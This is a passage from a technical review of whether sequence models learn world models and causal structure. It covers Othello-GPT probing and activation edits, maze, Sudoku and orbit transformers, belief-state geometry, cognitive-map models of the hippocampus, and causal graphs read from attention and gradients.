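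Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, which was not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of squares wrong on the untrained network, so the probe alone can't explain the low error.

Li and colleagues then chose a square in each of 1,000 positions and edited the activations at the last move until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. The model's predictions now largely matched the legal moves on the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The model can't have memorized which moves follow boards that no legal game could reach, yet on 1,000 such boards it made only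 0.06 errors per position after the edit.

The representation turned out to be linear after all. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the current player. Linear probes for these labels were 99.6% accurate, against 75% for black and white. Let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let p be 1 when the current player is black and −1 when white. Then

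colour = m × p, with 1 for black and −1 for white.

As in the test with the pipe and the clock, a linear probe can't recover the combination of m and p if the activations hold them separately. It can still identify empty squares, which make up about half of all squares over a game. With chance accuracy on the colour of the rest, it would be right about three quarters of the time, as the black-and-white probes were. Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

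With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues only had to add one direction to the activations to edit the board state. Changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc gave 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had just flipped. Subtracting it for one disc made the model predict mostly the moves that would be legal if that disc hadn't flipped (0.49 errors, against 1.69 without the edit).

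Updating the previous board by flipping discs after each move, as a human player does, would take about one layer per move, and a game can last 60 moves. An eight-layer model therefore has to work out each board largely afresh from the list of moves. It also seems to have shortcuts, because in the second half of a game the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in those cases, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model uses several methods at once.

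In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2 and Mistral. They report that all seven learned the board and represented it in similar ways. The section on causal graphs covers attempts to draw such graphs from the attention of Othello models.

The edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board state to decide which moves are legal. They don't test whether it uses the rule δ, which gives the next state from the current state and a move, because Li and colleagues edited the activations at the last move and looked only at the prediction that followed.

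### Mazes

For someone walking through a maze, the state is the cell they are in, and the rule is which cells connect. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, put the rule in the prompt as a list of connections in random order, separated by semicolons and followed by the start and the goal. The model had to write out the path. The mazes had no loops, so each had only one correct path. The two models they examined, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes and differed mainly in how they encoded token positions.

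In the first layer, some of Stan's attention heads and all of Terry's attended from each semicolon to the cells named just before it. This put information about both ends of a connection into the activation at the semicolon. Sparse autoencoders trained on that layer's output gave results consistent with this. Both models had one feature for each connection, and Stan also had a general feature that was active at all the semicolons. When Spies and colleagues patched the heads, the features for the corresponding connections changed.

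They then switched on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze, and the model often traced a path through the wall. Switching a feature off to remove a connection worked less often. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. That may be right, but the two edits weren't equally strong. To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to a high value at every semicolon, whereas removing one affected little more than the single semicolon where the feature was active. The names of the two cells also remained in the prompt, so later layers may have been able to recover the deleted connection.

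Stan's results don't settle the matter, because every attempt to remove a connection failed for an unrelated reason. The mazes for that test had an extra connection to remove, which made the prompt longer than Stan could handle. Adding a connection to Stan's activations worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan failed when the prompt itself listed the extra connection.

An earlier study, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, reports that linear representations of the maze appeared during training just as performance on new mazes improved sharply. Spies and colleagues add evidence that a model uses such representations. They edited its representation of which cell can follow which, part of the rule for how the state changes, and the model applied the edited rule as it wrote out the path. However, the prompt had stated the original rule, so the model didn't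 have to infer it from examples of movement.

### Sudoku

Othello-GPT represents the board square by square. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found a different organisation in a transformer trained on Sudoku, where each row, column and 3×3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. They trained it on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, including wrong guesses that the solver later took back, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then trained linear probes on its activations at the point where the clues end.

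| Question for the probe | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The model's information about cells is mostly a sum of information about rows, columns and boxes, although the second row might suggest that the model keeps a list for each cell of the digits that could still go there. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. If r, c and b are the directions for "already in this row", "already in this column" and "already in this box", the direction for "could still go here" should therefore be −(r + c + b). If all the row, column and box directions are perpendicular and equally long, two cells that share k of their three groups should have "could still go here" directions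 with a cosine similarity of k/3, which is 0.33 for one shared group and 0.67 for two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share none.

The model also uses these directions. In 300 puzzles, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. The model's first choice changed in 99% of cases. When they made the edit in the third or fourth layer, about three quarters of the new choices were legal.

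They also traced part of how the model applies the rules. Some attention heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box or a band of three boxes, lowering the scores of digits already there and raising those of missing digits. In the last layer, some neurons each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. As with Othello, these mechanisms explain how the model gets from the state to a legal move. The state directions remained valid as the grid filled up, but the probes' original thresholds no longer fit.

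### Beliefs about a hidden state

A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, but text often leaves the state it describes uncertain. After "The kitchen floor was wet", a reader might think a burst pipe likely and an upset bucket possible, then change those probabilities after the next sentence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such probabilities in transformers trained on hidden Markov processes. These processes move between hidden states at random and emit a token at every step, and an observer sees only the tokens.

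Their simplest example repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states. S₀ emits 0 and moves to S₁, S₁ emits 1 and moves to S_R, and S_R emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀.

Someone who knows these rules but starts watching at an arbitrary moment should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. S₁ can't emit 0, S₀ always does, and S_R does half the time. The probability that the process was in S₀ and emitted 0 is therefore 1/3, and the probability that it was in S_R and emitted 0 is 1/6. Dividing each by their total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the process was in S₀ and is now in S₁, and 1/3 that it was in S_R and is now in S₀. If the next token is 1, S₀ can't have emitted it, so the process must have been in S₁ and is now in S_R.

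In general, if η is the row of probabilities before token x, the new row is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

T(x) is a matrix of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, **1** is a column of ones, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the results of applying the rule to several short sequences.

| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
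|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Three of the rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. Following "0, 1", the token after next is certainly 0, while following "1, 0" it could be 0 or 1. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information that it needs one step later.

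For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues used another process with three hidden states, in which the observer never becomes certain. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three possible tokens has a fixed rule that maps the whole triangle into a smaller region. Applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, with patterns within patterns.

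Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional final activations to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the activations, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal isn't an artefact of the regression.

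Another process generates two random digits, then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Many different beliefs about the hidden state lead to the same next-token prediction, but distances between the model's representations followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than the distances between predictions (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

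This is a structure in time, unlike Gurnee and Tegmark's map, which places cities by location. Two histories share a point in the triangle if they imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The fractal comes from repeatedly updating those probabilities. A model that represented only the three hidden states would have just three points.

The transformer's activations are arranged as the updating rule predicts, but this doesn't show that the transformer has learned the rule. It could also compute each belief afresh from the whole sequence, as Othello-GPT seems to do with the board. Shai and colleagues point out that they tested only whether the model represents beliefs, not whether it performs the updates. They also didn't edit the activations, and their processes had at most five hidden states.

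### Legal turns on an incoherent map

In the experiments so far, models that predict well also represent the state well. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that good prediction doesn't guarantee a good representation of the state. For example, suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until all are full. A program that always picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states.

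Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is legal after only one history, the model should allow it only after that one. The continuations can be many moves long, so a model can't pass just by getting the next move right.

They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between intersections in Manhattan. Some learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks.

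| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states, different continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 in the last two columns. The low scores show that the models treated two routes to the same place differently, even though the probes could recover the location. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk model produced, and the map contained impossible streets and flyovers. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so the model's mistakes weren't just random.

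The faults had practical effects. Replacing 1% of turns with other legal ones reduced the shortest-path model's valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half of its turns were replaced. (Models trained on routes also bear on how brains represent space, the subject of the next section.)

Othello-GPT did well on both tests when trained on random games, and it played almost perfectly after forced detours. When trained on championship games, it did badly on the tests and failed as soon as detours were forced. One explanation is that random moves work like a randomised experiment. In a championship game, a move reflects both the position and the player's strategy, so some legal moves hardly ever occur. Random play includes them, which brings the data closer to Pearl's level of intervention. But the random datasets were also much larger, in both Othello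 and Manhattan, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of randomness from that of size.

The tests also have a weakness. Language models give every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to choose a cut-off probability above which a move counts as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) argues that the results are sensitive to this choice, and proposes a test with adversarial sequences that doesn't need a cut-off.

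### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what models rely on when they learn something new. They fine-tuned models on small sets of examples in which the answer depended only on the state, then tested how the models generalized to new examples. A model that relies on the state should give the same answer for two histories that end in the same state.

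One of their models had learned to predict the orbits of planets from 20 billion tokens of simulated positions, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When Vafa and colleagues further trained the model to predict this force, it did poorly. They searched for the formula that best described its predictions and got a different, meaningless formula for each of five sets of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law when they gave a model the true state.

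On Othello, the models often gave different answers for the same board when it was reached through different sequences of moves. They also tended to treat different boards alike when the legal next moves were the same. Vafa and colleagues link this to the conclusion by jylin04 and colleagues that an Othello model uses a "bag of heuristics" (a collection of partial rules) rather than a coherent model of the game.

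The Othello test may be harsher than it looks. Each board in its examples had a random label, so two boards that differed by one disc could have opposite labels. A model with an accurate linear code for the board would tend to treat such boards alike, and so do worse on the test. But this can't explain different answers for the same board.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shai and colleagues, whose transformer distinguished between beliefs that gave identical next-token predictions. Both can be right, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't rely on when it learns a new task. The design of transformers may also matter, since they can look back at earlier moves, while a recurrent network must carry everything it will need in a single running state. In a simpler test by Vafa and colleagues, where the state was a position on a short line, transformers consistently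 did worse than recurrent models and related designs.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replied directly to the result about orbits. The original model had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated vector for every bin, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, so the model lacked the accurate distances it would need to apply a law that depends on them.

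Liu and colleagues gave their transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force.

The reason is that Newton's law needs only a short history. For a small time step Δt, with r now the planet's position relative to its sun and M the sun's mass,

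r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Two positions aren't enough to determine the ellipse without the law of gravity, so a model with a short window has to compute the pull. With a long window, it can predict just as well from the shape of the path.

The reply shows that transformers can learn a rule for how states change, and that the failure Vafa and colleagues found isn't inevitable. It doesn't show that ordinary training leads to such rules. Liu and colleagues shortened the window because they knew that the next position depends only on the last few positions. A language model has no such restriction and can look back over the whole story to find out why Dana slipped.

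### From the state to the rule

A model can represent the state without representing the rule by which it changes. If it works out the correct board from the full list of moves each time, its boards will follow one another as the rules require, even if it never computes one board from the last. Probes at successive moves would give the same results for a model that updates the previous board.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing one disc in Othello-GPT's representation after move 20, supplying move 21 and probing the board again. If the model applies δ to a stored board, move 21 should flip the discs that it traps on the edited board. If the model recomputes the board from the list of moves, the original disc should return. When Li and colleagues edited a disc in one layer, the next layer sometimes restored it, which hints at the second outcome. They had to repeat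 the edit in every later layer.

The same test would work for a story. A model could represent the kitchen floor correctly after every sentence, wet after the pipe bursts and dry after someone mops, just from words like "wet" and "mopped". An experimenter could edit the model's representation of the pipe from burst to intact, continue the story without mentioning the floor, and check whether its representation of the floor changes to dry.

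## Spatial maps learned from sequences

Someone exploring a building sees one room after another and never the floor plan, so if she learns the layout, she must have worked it out from the sequence of rooms. *Topological Schemas of Memory Spaces* describes neuroscientists' two main accounts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. One treats it as a map of the surroundings, and the other as a memory for episodes that places each event among those before and after it. The accounts could both be right if learning sequences can produce a map.

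The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the idea of a cognitive map, an internal model in the brain that predicts where actions lead, even along routes the animal has never taken. *The hippocampus as a generative model* recounts his finding that rats that had explored a maze could find shortcuts to rewards and new routes when he blocked the old ones. Neuroscientists later discovered place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires in a particular spot. They also found grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each of which fires at many spots arranged in a regular lattice.

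### Predicting what comes after a step

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, trained a modified transformer to move around grids in which every place held a randomly chosen item. Given each step, the model had to predict the item it would reach. Suppose it sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. It has never gone west from the pig, but the next item must be the cat because the four steps form a loop. The model trained on many grids with different items, so it could carry over to a new grid only its knowledge of how steps combine.

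An ordinary transformer gives each token a position encoding, a vector that indicates where the token is in the text. Whittington and colleagues replaced it with a vector e that changes with every step:

e(t+1) = σ(e(t)W_a).

Here W_a is a learned matrix for the action a, such as "north", and σ is a fixed function. Attention compares only these vectors and copies only the items. If moving north, east, south and west returns e to its starting value, the current position matches the one stored with the cat, and attention retrieves "cat". The position encoding thus represents a place in the grid rather than in the text.

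After training, some entries of e were active at places arranged in a lattice, like grid cells. Others were active in parallel stripes, like the band cells neuroscientists have reported. The attention weights for individual memories were high around single spots, like place cells. The model was not given coordinates, but Whittington and colleagues had built in much of the structure needed for a map by giving each action its own matrix and separating places from items. They argue that the model's equations closely match those of an existing theory of the hippocampus. They don't claim the resemblance shows that brains work like transformers.

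### Two grey walls in a corridor

*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) presents a model with less built-in knowledge of space, the clone-structured causal graph. The model receives only a sequence of observations and actions. Its main difficulty is that different places can look the same, so it gives each observation several hidden states, called clones, and learns where each action leads from each clone.

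A corridor has a door at the left end, followed by a grey wall, a window, an identical grey wall and a staircase. A walker steps left or right at random and records only her steps and what she sees. If a learner has one state for "grey wall", a step right from it leads to the window half the time and to the staircase the other half. If it has two clones of that state, one for each wall, every step has a definite result.

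| State | After a step left | After a step right |
|---|---|---|
| Door | – | Grey 1 |
| Grey 1 | Door | Window |
| Window | Grey 1 | Grey 2 |
| Grey 2 | Window | Staircase |
| Staircase | Grey 2 | – |

Drawing an arrow for each entry gives a plan of the corridor, although the walker recorded no positions. The learner had to merge some histories as well as separate others. The walker can reach Grey 2 by stepping right from the window or left from the staircase, and one clone represents both histories because the same things can happen next.

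To find such a table, the model adjusts its probabilities to make the recorded walk as likely as possible. The probability of a walk with observations x and actions a is

P(x, a) = Σ P(z₁) ∏ P(zₙ₊₁ | zₙ, aₙ) P(aₙ | zₙ),

where zₙ is the clone at step n and the sum covers every way of assigning clones to the observations.

Raju and colleagues argue that animals, too, must learn about space from sequences, because they can't sense their coordinates. They describe space as a "latent sequence", meaning that a place is a hidden state the learner infers from the order of its steps and sensations. The model recovered the layout of a simulated 7×7 room from 50,000 steps. When the walker saw only what was nearby in the direction it faced, the model used four clones for each location, one per heading.

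A clone can also represent both a place and the lap on which it is visited. Some hippocampal cells in rats respond most strongly at a spot on one lap of a track. Raju and colleagues trained their model on three laps followed by a reward, and it developed different clones for the same spot on different laps. In two identical rooms joined by a corridor, however, the same clones were active in both rooms, as place cells are in rats. The sequences inside the rooms are the same for so many steps that the model has trouble separating them. When the rooms faced opposite ways, the rats' cells distinguished them, but the model did so only after retraining with an asymmetric connection between the rooms or with a compass signal.

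*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to images of handwritten digits. This version recovered the layouts of four small grids even though each visit to a place produced a new image of its digit. People also learn structure from sequences. *Neurophysiological Evidence for Cognitive Map Formation during Sequence Learning* used reaction times to infer people's maps of which items could follow which, and found that activity in the temporal lobe most often reflected those maps. Park and colleagues, who had Llama form a grid from a random walk in its prompt, point to very similar results in people who saw images instead of words.

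### Is the graph causal?

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) called the model a clone-structured *cognitive* graph. Raju and colleagues changed "cognitive" to "causal" and write that the model "supports causal semantics" and learning from interventions.

The table gives P(Window | Grey 1, right). In the model, the choice of action depends only on the current state, so this equals P(Window | Grey 1, do(right)), the probability of Window when the walker is made to step right from Grey 1. If the states are correct, the graph can therefore be used to answer Pearl's second-level questions about the walker's own movements. Raju and colleagues also changed the arrows to represent a locked door, and the model then planned a route around it.

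However, these arrows differ from those in the causal graph of Dana's kitchen, because the grey wall doesn't cause the window and the walker can go back the way she came. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) describes the recovered graph as the "latent causal structure" of an environment such as a room. For a room, this structure includes which places each movement connects, but not what would happen if somebody opened the window.

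### Random walks and shortest paths

Whittington et al. and Raju et al. designed their models to learn maps. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess et al. (2025) instead trained and tested three versions of an ordinary transformer, GPT-2 small. Each sequence described a 4×4 grid whose places had new two-letter names, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", so the model had to work out every grid from its prompt.

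| Model | Walk in the text | Training task | Result on 5×5 grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Random, 120 steps | Predict each step of the walk | 98.3% of next steps |
| Shortest-path | Visits all 16 places once | Write a shortest path | 3.6% of paths from edge to edge |
| Fine-tuned shortest-path | Random, 10 to 50 steps | Write a shortest path | 42.2% of shortest paths |

Only the foraging model did well on larger grids, though the tests in the last column differ in difficulty. A linear probe for a place's coordinates had an R² of 0.15 in that model's first layer and about 0.93 by layer 8 of 12. In the last two layers, the model grouped places by the moves available from them, with separate clusters for corners and a single cluster for the centre. The shortest-path model never formed a clear grid. It had almost identical representations for places that mirror each other across the middle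 of the grid.

To find the layer at which the foraging model stops depending on the directions, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations of all earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer, then had the model predict the place that would complete a loop. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers, but 100% from layer 8 onwards. For a step out and back, accuracy had already recovered by layer 2, because some heads in the first layer look up the previous place. The two shortest-path models recovered only gradually and depended on the direction words throughout. They conclude that the foraging model has a self-sufficient map by layer 8, while the other models keep working out positions from the path.

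The probe and the ablation both point to layer 8, but the ablation shows only that the model has by then moved the information it needs out of the direction words. The model could have copied each direction into the place name next to it without combining the directions into coordinates. Editing a place's coordinates and checking whether the model's answer changes would be a more direct test. The ablations also used different tasks, completing loops for the foraging model and finding shortest paths for the others.

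It isn't clear that random walks produced the map, either. The foraging model was trained to predict every step of its walks, whereas the other models were trained to predict only the shortest path at the end. The fine-tuned model was given random walks but wasn't trained to predict them, and it still depended on the direction words. This suggests the prediction task matters more than the kind of walk, although the fine-tuned model may have kept the method it learned earlier.

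Vafa and colleagues reconstructed their Manhattan map, with its impossible streets, from a model that was also trained on random walks. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines that model's internal mechanisms and reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. If this is correct, the impossible streets come from the mechanisms that locate the model on its map and guide its route. A map reconstructed from a model's routes would then not show whether the errors come from the internal map or from how the model uses it.

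### Different routes to the same place

A good map can discard the order of the steps that produced it. For example, state Grey 2 in the corridor doesn't record whether the walker came from the window or the staircase. Whittington and colleagues' model likewise adds a memory only if it hasn't already stored that item at that place. They designed it this way to stop attention from favouring places the model visits often, but it also means the model keeps no separate record of a second visit.

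*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) shows this loss of order inside a trained transformer. Small transformers learned to predict random walks on a grid that had to end at a set place after 20 steps. If Δᵢ is the i-th step, the first attention block computes approximately

(1/t) Σ Δᵢ = x_t / t,

where x_t is the walker's position after t steps. It also encodes the elapsed time, roughly as log t. North then east gives the same average as east then north, so these features preserve the walker's position and the time but not the order of the moves. In most of the models, they accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations after that block. Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well without isolating such a map, so good prediction doesn't require one in this form.

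A learned map can preserve the order of observations if that order helps prediction, as the clones for separate laps show. A transformer can also attend to earlier tokens, and Pink and colleagues found an attention head in Llama that helps it recall which passage of a novel came first. But a map alone is not evidence of episodic memory.

In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) built transformers that work by ignoring the order of steps. The models learn an angle for each token and rotate their position encodings by the sum of the angles so far. Without being told which tokens are actions, they learn angles near zero for observations and opposite angles for opposite steps. On a two-dimensional grid, single-layer MapFormers predicted the items at revisited places almost perfectly, compared with 82% for a four-layer transformer with standard position encodings. On longer walks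 with more empty places, the standard transformer fell to 68%, while the best MapFormers stayed near 100%.

Adding angles works because steps on an open grid lead to the same place in any order. For many events, though, order matters. A floor ends up dry if someone mops it after a pipe bursts, but wet if they mop it before. Family relations also depend on order, since a parent's sibling is an aunt or uncle, while a sibling's parent is usually one's own parent. Rambaud and colleagues show that a MapFormer can learn maps like this if it uses transformations whose order matters, but it then has to compute them one after another. A language model they trained with the simpler, additive method predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer, but did not clearly improve on tests of grammar.

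A clone graph can handle mopping and bursting because it learns the result of each action from each state separately. It could have states for a wet and a dry floor, with "mop" leading from one to the other. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* describes clone graphs that model text. There, the observations are words and the only action is to move to the next word, so the arrows show only what follows what. To separate the church clock from the causes of the burst, the learner would need other evidence, such as stories in which somebody stops the clock and the pipe bursts anyway.

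## Causal graphs recovered from attention, gradients and embeddings

Several groups claim that a transformer trained only to predict its data also learns a causal graph of the process that produced the data. They have looked for this graph in attention weights, in the sensitivity of outputs to inputs, and in embeddings. An old example about a barometer is a good test of all these claims.

### A barometer and a storm

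When air pressure drops, a barometer falls and a storm often follows. The barometer predicts the storm without causing it, so the causal graph is barometer ← pressure → storm. Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days. On 90% of low-pressure days the barometer reads "low", and on 90% there is a storm. On other days each has a probability of 10%. Then

P(storm | low reading) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

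After a high reading, the probability is 0.18. If someone turns the needle to "low" by hand, the probability stays at 0.5, because the needle has no effect on the weather.

A log that records pressure, barometer readings and storms contains evidence that the barometer isn't a direct cause of storms. On low-pressure days, the probability of a storm is 90% whatever the barometer reads. If the log leaves out the pressure, the barometer is the best predictor available, and any model that predicts well has to use it. Predictive dependence therefore gives the right causal graph only if there are no hidden common causes.

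### Attention to the parent

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves for a simple case that training makes attention encode a causal graph. In this case, each position in a sequence has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token influences the token at that position. The graph is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities that link a parent's token to its child's differ between sequences, so a model has to learn the graph during training and estimate the probabilities from the prompt.

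A transformer can do this with two attention layers. In the first, every position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends to all earlier positions whose parent's token matches its own, and the model averages the tokens at those positions to predict the next token.

Training finds this solution because the gradient favours attention to the position that carries the most information about the current one. The measure of information is

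I(Y; Z) = Σ P(y)P(z) (P(y, z) / (P(y)P(z)) − 1)²,

which is zero when Y and Z are independent. Information can only be lost along a chain of causes, so the parent scores higher than any other earlier position. In the barometer example, the storm scores 0.64 with the pressure and 0.41 with the barometer. Attention from the storm to the pressure grows faster, and because attention weights sum to 1, the pressure ends up with nearly all of it. If the pressure isn't in the sequence, the barometer has the highest remaining score and attracts the attention instead.

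The measure is also symmetric, so the direction of each arrow comes from the order of the tokens, in which parents always come before their children.

The proof covers a transformer without MLP layers in which most weights are fixed in advance and the two attention layers are trained one after the other. For tokens with several parents, Nichani and colleagues constructed a solution with one attention head per parent. They found that trained models converge to this solution but have not proved that they must. In all these tasks, every parent is a token in the sequence, so the problem of the unrecorded pressure can't arise.

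### A graph from the last attention layer

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, recover a separate graph for each sequence from a trained model's attention. They start from a linear causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some independent noise:

X = GX + U, so X = (I − G)⁻¹U = (I + G + G² + …)U.

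G(i, j) is the strength of the arrow from j to i, and (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the influence of j on i along every path. The output of an attention layer has a similar form, Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights and V the value vectors. Both A and (I − G)⁻¹ have zeros above the diagonal, because tokens can't attend to later tokens and causes come before effects. Dividing each row of A by its diagonal entry gives it ones on the diagonal, as (I − G)⁻¹ has. Rohekar and colleagues set the two matrices equal. If D is the diagonal of A, the covariance between tokens is then

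C = (D⁻¹A)(D⁻¹A)ᵀ.

Suppose a sequence lists the pressure, the barometer and the storm in that order, and each of the last two puts half its attention on the pressure and half on itself.

| Token | Row of A | Row of D⁻¹A | Row of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Barometer | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Storm | ½, 0, ½ | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |

The barometer and the storm have a covariance of 1, although neither attends to the other. Holding the pressure fixed reduces the covariance to 1 − (1 × 1)/1 = 0. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of tokens and deletes a link when a statistical test of this kind finds no remaining association, so it deletes the link between the barometer and the storm.

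The derivation has two weak points. First, it treats the value vectors as independent noise, but in the last layer of a deep transformer they already contain information that earlier layers moved between tokens. Second, it is meant to allow for hidden common causes by deleting their rows and columns from (I − G)⁻¹, but this also removes the correlations those causes produce. For example, if air pressure affects both a barometer and a storm, deleting pressure from the matrix leaves the other two with zero covariance, although they are correlated. A trained model would more likely attend from the storm to the barometer. The algorithm would then find a link between them, but with only two variables it could not distinguish an arrow from a hidden common cause.

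Rohekar and colleagues applied the method to the Othello model that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, and to a chess model trained on about 2.9 million real games. In one Othello opening, the third move was possible only because the first had flipped a disc, and the fourth depended on the first two. The recovered graph had exactly those arrows. In a chess opening, one arrow led from White's first move to a reply it had prompted, so the graphs can mix what the rules allow with what players tend to do.

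Most of their evidence comes from a confidence score for each graph. When two tokens are independent, the p-values of the tests should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and when they are dependent, the p-values should cluster near 0. The score is

R = H_ind − H_dep,

where H_ind is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values above the threshold of 0.01, and H_dep is the entropy of those below it. R is high when the tests separate the two groups clearly.

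On 1,000 random Othello games, the average score was higher when the model's next move was legal than when it was illegal. The difference was statistically significant for games of 15 to 22 moves. When the scores used only unconditional associations between pairs of tokens, it was significant at just one length, so the conditional tests add information. Removing the lowest-scoring attention heads also harmed the model's ability to make legal moves less than removing the highest-scoring ones.

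Removing heads is an intervention, and it supports the claim that heads with clear-cut patterns matter for legal play. It doesn't show that their graphs are right, because R measures how decisive the tests are, not how accurate the graph is. A confusing position could lower both the score and the model's accuracy without either affecting the other. In Othello, the rules determine which earlier moves made a given move possible, so researchers could check the graphs over thousands of games. Rohekar and colleagues accept that attention captures only associations, the first of Pearl's levels, and that reading causes from them requires further assumptions.

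### Causes read from gradients

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, measure how a transformer's predictions respond to its inputs. Their data are time series, such as readings from many sensors, and the transformer learns to predict each variable's next value from the last L time steps. If y is the next value of one variable and x is an earlier value of any variable, the measure is

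H = E[(∂ log p(y | past) / ∂x)²].

This is the average squared change in the predicted log-probability of y per small change in x. Wang and colleagues prove that H is above zero exactly when x is a direct cause of y, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Once the recorded direct causes of y are known, hidden influences create no further dependence between y and the other recorded variables.
- Every effect takes at least one time step.
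- The last L steps include all the direct causes.
- No effects happen to cancel out exactly.

In practice they use a related score, layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient and gives less noisy results. They average the size of the score over many samples and keep the k highest-scoring causes for each variable.

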